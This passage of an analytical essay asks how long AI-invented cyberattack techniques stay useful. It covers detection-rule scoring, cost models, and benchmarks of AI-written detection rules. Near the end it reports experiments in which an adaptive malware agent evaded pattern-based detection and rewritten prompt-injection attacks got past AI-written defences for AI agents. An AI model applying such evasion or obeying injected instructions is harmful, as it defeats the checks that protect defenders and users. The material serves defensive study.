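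Cost alone probably won't stop attackers from using AI to search for new techniques. In September Google described the price of advanced models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. It later found stolen or unauthorised model access on sale for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 1.4 billion tokens that the planning agents read in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions would cost between $140 and $35,000. A state-backed group could easily afford a search of that size. It would also need a reliable way to test the ideas. STAC6994 has already built a laboratory for testing existing techniques.

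Anthropic's records could help show whether attackers are unable to invent new techniques or see no need to. Attackers who tried and failed would have made repeated requests for ideas, while those who saw no need would have asked only for help with known methods. The published study counts the techniques but doesn't compare these two kinds of request.

The remaining possibility is that attackers have used new techniques without anyone recognising them. The frameworks that investigators know best are noisy. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does not try to hide its activity by default, and that the NCSC expects future frameworks to be stealthier. Evidence from ARTEX may therefore not be representative of AI-assisted attacks that are harder to detect.

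Investigators can also see a new method and miss AI's role in it. If the criminals who carried out the two-factor bypass of May 2026 had removed the signs of AI from their script, investigators might have taken it for the work of a talented person. A technique that AI invented could already be on record under a human group's name.

But attackers can keep a technique secret only if they use it rarely. Each additional victim makes it more likely that someone will investigate an unexplained theft, and Push Security discovered ConsentFix after attackers had used it against only a few of its customers. Any undiscovered techniques are therefore probably few, and attackers probably save them for valuable targets. If such techniques exist, investigators should find some of them when they re-examine old intrusions, as long as the victims kept the right records for long enough.

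The main reason ordinary criminals haven't used new techniques is probably that they haven't needed to. This explains less about the most capable spies, who have better reasons to invent techniques and are better at hiding them. The absence of reports is therefore only weak evidence about whether these spies have invented any.

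## Whether a cheap new technique stays useful

A new technique is useful to an attacker only until defenders can detect it. Some new techniques fail on first use because a detection rule written for an older technique also detects them, while others work for years. How long a technique lasts depends partly on what existing rules detect and partly on how quickly defenders write and install new ones.

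### Scoring a rule by what the attacker can change

Summiting the Pyramid, the method that Adams and colleagues describe, scores a detection rule by how hard it is for an attacker to avoid. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* presents the method as a grid, where a rule's row depends on what it detects.

| Level | What the rule relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value the attacker can change at will | A file's name or hash, or a server's address |
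| 2 | Something built into a tool the attacker brings | The options that start the tool |
| 3 | Something built into a tool the victim already has | The options of a standard Windows program |
| 4 | Something that some ways of carrying out the technique must do | A log entry that Windows writes for most new scheduled tasks |
| 5 | Something that every way of carrying out the technique must do | The record that Windows keeps of every scheduled task |

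The column is a letter that shows where the records come from. A stands for logs that applications write, U for records from the part of Windows where ordinary programs run, and K for records from the kernel, the core of the system, which attackers find hardest to manipulate. If a rule requires two things at once, it gets the score of the weaker one, because an attacker only has to change one.

Adams and colleagues use a separate grid for network traffic. It scores rules that use a message's header higher than rules that read its contents, because attackers can disguise the contents.

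### The example of scheduled tasks

Windows can run a program at a set time, which companies use for backups and updates. Intruders use the same feature to restart their malware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job* starts with a public rule that Florian Roth wrote in 2019 to detect this. The rule requires both the name of a standard Windows program and the option that makes the program create a task. The option is at level 3, because an attacker can't easily change how Microsoft's program works. But an attacker can copy the program and rename the copy, so the rule as a whole scores only 1K. The rule also misses tasks scheduled in other ways, such as through PowerShell.

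However someone creates a task, Windows stores a file for it and adds entries to the registry, its database of settings. A rule that detects the file scores 5U, and one that detects the registry entries scores 5K. The letter is less certain than the number, because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search* puts some of the same records under U. The registry rule has to cover changes to existing entries, or an attacker could avoid it by altering an old task. An AI that rewrote the attacker's script a thousand times would not get past the registry rule, because each version would still have to add or change those entries.

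Harmless software leaves them too, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* ends with a lower-scoring rule. That rule uses a log entry that Windows writes when someone creates a task through the graphical tool, PowerShell or the standard program. It misses tasks that an attacker writes directly into the registry, but raises far fewer false alarms.

The next step is to exclude tasks that the company knows are harmless. It is safer to identify them by the program they run than by name, because an attacker can give a task any name but must specify the real program for the task to work. The example begins by excluding a single Adobe program, stored in a folder that an intruder can't change without administrator rights. The finished rule scores 4A. Defenders should keep their exclusions secret, since attackers can read the public rules.

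So the recommended rule has a gap that its designers know about. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025) combines several kinds of record, including registry changes, to cover more ways of scheduling a task. It leaves some settings for each organisation to tune.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains how the centre's measure of implementation coverage counts such gaps. Implementations are ways of carrying out a technique that differ in what happens on the computer. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's coverage of that technique is 2/8. The centre used a language model to compile the implementations from MITRE's catalogue and a public library of test attacks, so even a score of 8/8 would cover only documented methods.

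Many companies probably score much lower. MITRE Engenuity (2024) quotes a consultant who judged 99.4% of an unnamed client's detection content obsolete, partly because attackers could easily avoid it. That is one anecdote, from slides promoting the method. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 public rules and also concluded that a technique's label on a rule does not show how well the rule covers it. An attacker with AI may be able to get past many supposedly behavioural rules by changing procedures, without inventing a technique.

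### Which kinds of novelty get past a rule

| What is new | Rule based on a detail the attacker can change | Rule based on something the technique can't avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Tool variant | Usually fails | Still works |
| Vulnerability | Fails if it describes an older exploit | May miss the break-in but detect what follows |
| Procedure | Often fails | Still works |
| Chain | Fails if it expects a fixed order of steps | Detects single steps, which may look harmless |
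| Technique | Fails | Fails for that step, though rules for other steps still work |
| Tactic | Fails | May detect familiar steps towards the new goal |

A level 5 rule for scheduled tasks does nothing against an intruder who keeps access without scheduling a task. At any single step of an attack, old rules therefore miss most new techniques but still catch most new procedures.

Hiding one step of an intrusion helps an attacker much less than skipping several. If an intrusion has ten steps and each has a 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 65%. Replacing one step with an undetectable new technique lowers that chance to 61%. If the new technique also makes five other steps unnecessary, the chance falls to 34%.

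### The price of broad rules

Suppose staff and software at a large company create 10,000 harmless scheduled tasks a day, and an intruder creates one a month. A rule that flagged every new task would catch the intruder, but nobody could read 10,000 alerts a day. A rule that flagged only 1% of the harmless tasks would raise 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 for each real one. At ten minutes per alert, checking them would take nearly 17 hours a day.

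Those figures are invented, but the problem is general. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) says the central difficulty of intrusion detection is that most alerts are false when attacks are rare. The paper therefore judges detection systems by what they catch within a fixed number of alerts.

Some techniques look the same whether an intruder or an employee is using them. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls these techniques ambiguous and recommends working out the intent from context, such as what else happened on the computer and which steps came before. It also ranks log sources by qualities such as detail, speed and volume, so that defenders can collect the few that help most.

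A technique that blends in with normal work can be as useful to an attacker as one that leaves no trace. Defenders may have a record of it and even a rule that would detect it, but have to switch the rule off because it also flags their own administrators.

### A simple cost model

In a passage that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense quotes, Bianco wrote that defenders deny attackers an indicator once they can respond to it quickly enough. The same reasoning applies to techniques. If an attacker always needs one working technique, the yearly cost is the cost of developing a technique divided by its useful life in years:

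yearly cost = cost of one technique ÷ useful life in years

The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has published reliable prices or lifetimes for new techniques.

| Cost of one technique | Useful life | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |
| $5,000 | 2 years | $2,500 |
| $5,000 | 6 months | $10,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 month | $60,000 |
| $5,000 | 18 days | About $100,000 |
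| $5,000 | 1 week | About $260,000 |

If AI cuts the price of a new technique from $200,000 to $5,000 and defenders respond no faster, the attacker saves 97.5%. But if defenders also cut the technique's useful life from two years to one month, the attacker has to buy 24 times as many. The yearly cost then falls from $100,000 to $60,000, a saving of only 40%.

Defenders would have to make each technique useless within about 18 days to cancel the saving completely, or in less than two days if the price fell to $500. Faster response can therefore offset a large fall in the price of invention, but not an unlimited one.

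A technique also stays useful longer against some victims than others. Suppose half of all companies install a rule within a month and the other half take two years. An attacker who needs to get into one of the faster companies pays $60,000 a year, while one who will settle for any victim can target the slower companies and pays $2,500. The faster companies protect themselves, but they make invention much more expensive for criminals only if other organisations install the rule too.

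The formula does not fit an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A spy who wants one set of documents from one ministry pays $5,000 instead of $200,000 and doesn't care whether the technique still works next month. A response helps the ministry only if it comes before the theft is over. If the intruder is as fast as Storm-0940, a rule that arrives the next day comes too late for this ministry, though it may protect others.

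For attacks on many organisations at once, the cost per victim matters more than the cost per year. At Vapor Panda's pace of nine victims in 11 days, a group using a $5,000 technique that lasted a month would hit about 25 victims, at a cost of $200 per victim. A slower group that used a $200,000 technique against one victim a week for two years would hit 104, at about $1,900 per victim.

Most of that difference comes from speed. At Vapor Panda's pace, the expensive technique would produce about 600 victims in two years, for roughly $330 each, so cheap invention again saves only 40%. Defenders who want to reduce the number of victims may therefore gain as much from slowing attacks as from making techniques expensive.

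### How well AI writes detection rules

Whether defenders can respond in weeks depends partly on how quickly they can write a rule. Microsoft says an analyst takes hours to days to turn a threat report into a tested rule, while an AI agent takes minutes, with a person validating the result.

The rules are also cheap, but early ones were narrow. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, tested an agent that their company, Sublime Security, built to write rules for malicious email. They hid a human expert's rule from the agent, gave it one email the rule would have caught, and asked it to write its own. They compared 11 pairs of human and agent rules on about 45,000 emails. The agent's rules cost $1.51 to $5.13 each.

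The human experts' rules flagged 3,345 malicious emails in total, and the agent's flagged 740. The agent's rules raised fewer false alarms, 16 compared with 66, mainly because they flagged fewer emails. About 98% of alerts were correct in both groups. All 16 of the agent's false alarms came from its rule against emails impersonating the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. That rule caught 116 malicious emails, while the corresponding human rule caught 33. The agent was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it saw only one example of each attack, while the experts had seen many.

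The two sets of rules were about equally brittle, averaging 69 on a scale where 100 is worst. Bertiger and colleagues calculated this from the text of the rules, rewarding behavioural conditions and penalising exact matches. They did not have anyone try to evade the rules.

Attacks that span several systems are harder to write detection rules for. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks based on published threat reports. An agent had to find the relevant report, explore logs from simulated attacks and write a rule that detected the attack. Agents earned partial credit for intermediate steps, and the finished rule counted for 65% of the score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 out of 1. The average across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines and 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, all of which involved several steps.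 The cloud figure is an average score that includes partial credit, although Microsoft has described it as a 28% success rate.

Newer systems do somewhat better. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* reports a new top score of 0.685 in results that include Mythos Preview. Agentpedia quotes a score of 72.1 out of 100, which Sakana AI announced in July for a system that coordinates several agents. But the test begins with a report that somebody has already written. Removing the reports and related tools lowered the scores of the five best models in the original test by 0.08 to 0.15. The test also didn't include as much data as a large company's security team handles.

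*RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a system that writes rules from recordings of malware's network traffic instead of from reports. The system runs each rule to check that it loads, detects the malware and doesn't flag harmless traffic, and sends rules that fail back for repair. Across 1,296 recordings, checking and repair cut the false-positive rate from 0.128% to 0.006%. If those rates held on a network with a million harmless connections a day, false alarms would fall from 1,280 a day to 60.

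The quality of the rules improved less, from 0.443 to 0.539 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely their alerts match those of expert rules. With Claude Opus 5, the system reached 0.656 on a smaller sample. Many such rules detect particular domain names or web addresses, which attackers can easily replace. Ur Rehman and colleagues did not test the rules against an attacker trying to avoid them.

*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for attackers who switch techniques. Its system, ARMS, takes a rule for one technique and writes rules for others that an attacker might use instead. It finds these by looking for techniques that MITRE groups together, that have similar descriptions or that need the same conditions. It discards those that couldn't work on the company's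 systems, then bases each new rule on a published test attack.

ARMS produced between 168 and 179 new rules from 50 public ones, depending on the model. Reviewers judged 89% to 96% of the new rules valid. When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues simulated an attack on a Windows machine, at least 94.1% of the applicable rules detected the behaviour they were meant to. ChatGPT on its own produced only 93 rules, about a third of them copies of the originals. ARMS used small models, including GPT-4o-mini, that were already old by 2026.

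The simulated attack measured detections but not how often the rules would flag employees' normal work. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues recommend human review at first and say ARMS can't handle zero-days or wholly new tools. ARMS could therefore help defenders prepare for the 70 published techniques that STAC6994's agents tested, but not for a technique nobody has described.

### The rest of the response

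Writing a detection rule is only part of the defenders' delay. Suppose they take 20 days to notice a new technique, three to write and test a rule, and seven to install it everywhere. If AI cut the writing and testing to almost nothing, the technique would still be useful for about 27 days instead of 30. Ur Rehman and colleagues note that gathering, analysing and reporting information about a threat can take days or weeks.

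Defenders can move faster when a threat is public. React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, was disclosed on 3 December 2025. Within five days, intruders were active on vulnerable machines, and defenders had shared a recording of the attack traffic and rules to detect it. But when one group uses a technique quietly, no public announcement alerts defenders.

Installing a rule can also be harder than copying it, because companies keep different logs, name the same fields differently and differ in what they consider normal activity. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues point out that small differences like these can make a correct rule unusable. AI can translate the rule, but it can't detect an action the company never recorded.

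### Searching for gaps in the rules

Attackers can use AI to look for behaviour that the rules miss, as STAC6994 did in its laboratory. In an experiment in *Whetstones* (2026), an adaptive malware agent got past every pattern based on MITRE's known techniques by behaving like ordinary software, although the timing of its actions still made it detectable.

*CAITLYN* (2026) tested AI-written defences for AI agents against attacks that hide instructions in what the agents read. An attacker who could see the defences and had five tries at rewriting each attack got 38 of the previously blocked attacks (33.6%) past them. The defender then blocked all 38 with one update.

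The defender's update also raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2%. If every update added another 1.6 percentage points, the rate would pass 16% after ten updates, and people would stop using the defence. An attacker who can force defenders to keep broadening their rules may eventually win because the alerts become useless. The experiment covered only one update, so it doesn't show whether later ones would raise the rate as much.

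### Limits that don't depend on recognising the technique

Defenders can also limit what an intruder can do, even if they don't recognise the technique. If an account can read only payroll records, an attacker who takes it over gets only those records, whether they guessed the password or invented a new way to steal it. Network layout can have a similar effect, as on the segmented military range where AI attackers ran out of alternatives. Such limits work even the first time a technique is used, so they help against the spy who needs to succeed only once.

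Rules about how people log in can block a whole method of attack. According to Virtualization Review, a company can block device code phishing with an access policy in Microsoft's login service. Rewriting the fake page would then not get an attacker in. But the company may have to exempt some devices that rely on device code login, and attackers could look for those exemptions.

These limits do not stop every technique. ConsentFix, for example, got past passkeys. Limits also fail when the software that enforces them has a flaw or is set up incorrectly. An exploit that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's removes the limits on that account, and a mistake like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy can let attackers get around the network's layout. Strict limits may therefore push attackers towards finding vulnerabilities, where AI has helped them most.

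Several separate limits are much harder to get past than one. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of three limits, and the limits are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 2.7%. The limits are not independent if one administrator's password controls all three.

### Finding techniques before attackers do

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers. They can also test the results better, because they can try a technique on their own network and see whether it raises an alert.

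Parts of this process already exist. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes software that turns the results of simulated attacks into draft rules, though it does not claim the rules are ready for use. Microsoft describes using AI to compare descriptions of attacks with a company's existing rules and suggest what is missing. This comparison relies mainly on similar wording, so it can count a rule as covering an attack when the rule applies to something narrower. Microsoft also warns that models' answers can vary between runs, and says experts should test the suggestions on real data.

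If defenders find a technique first, it may never work against companies that prepare for it. But to prepare other companies, defenders usually have to publish a description of the technique, and STAC6994's agents learned from such articles. Publication can make an organisation that ignores the advice easier to attack than before. Defenders can reduce this risk by giving software makers and security companies time to act before they publish, as Google did with the two-factor bypass.

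Searching first helps defenders most if they and attackers tend to find the same things. There is some evidence that they would. AI attackers on the same range kept choosing similar methods, and maintainers had already patched some of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents found. Searching first is less likely to help against a skilled attacker who, like Kettle, gives a model unusual material to work from.
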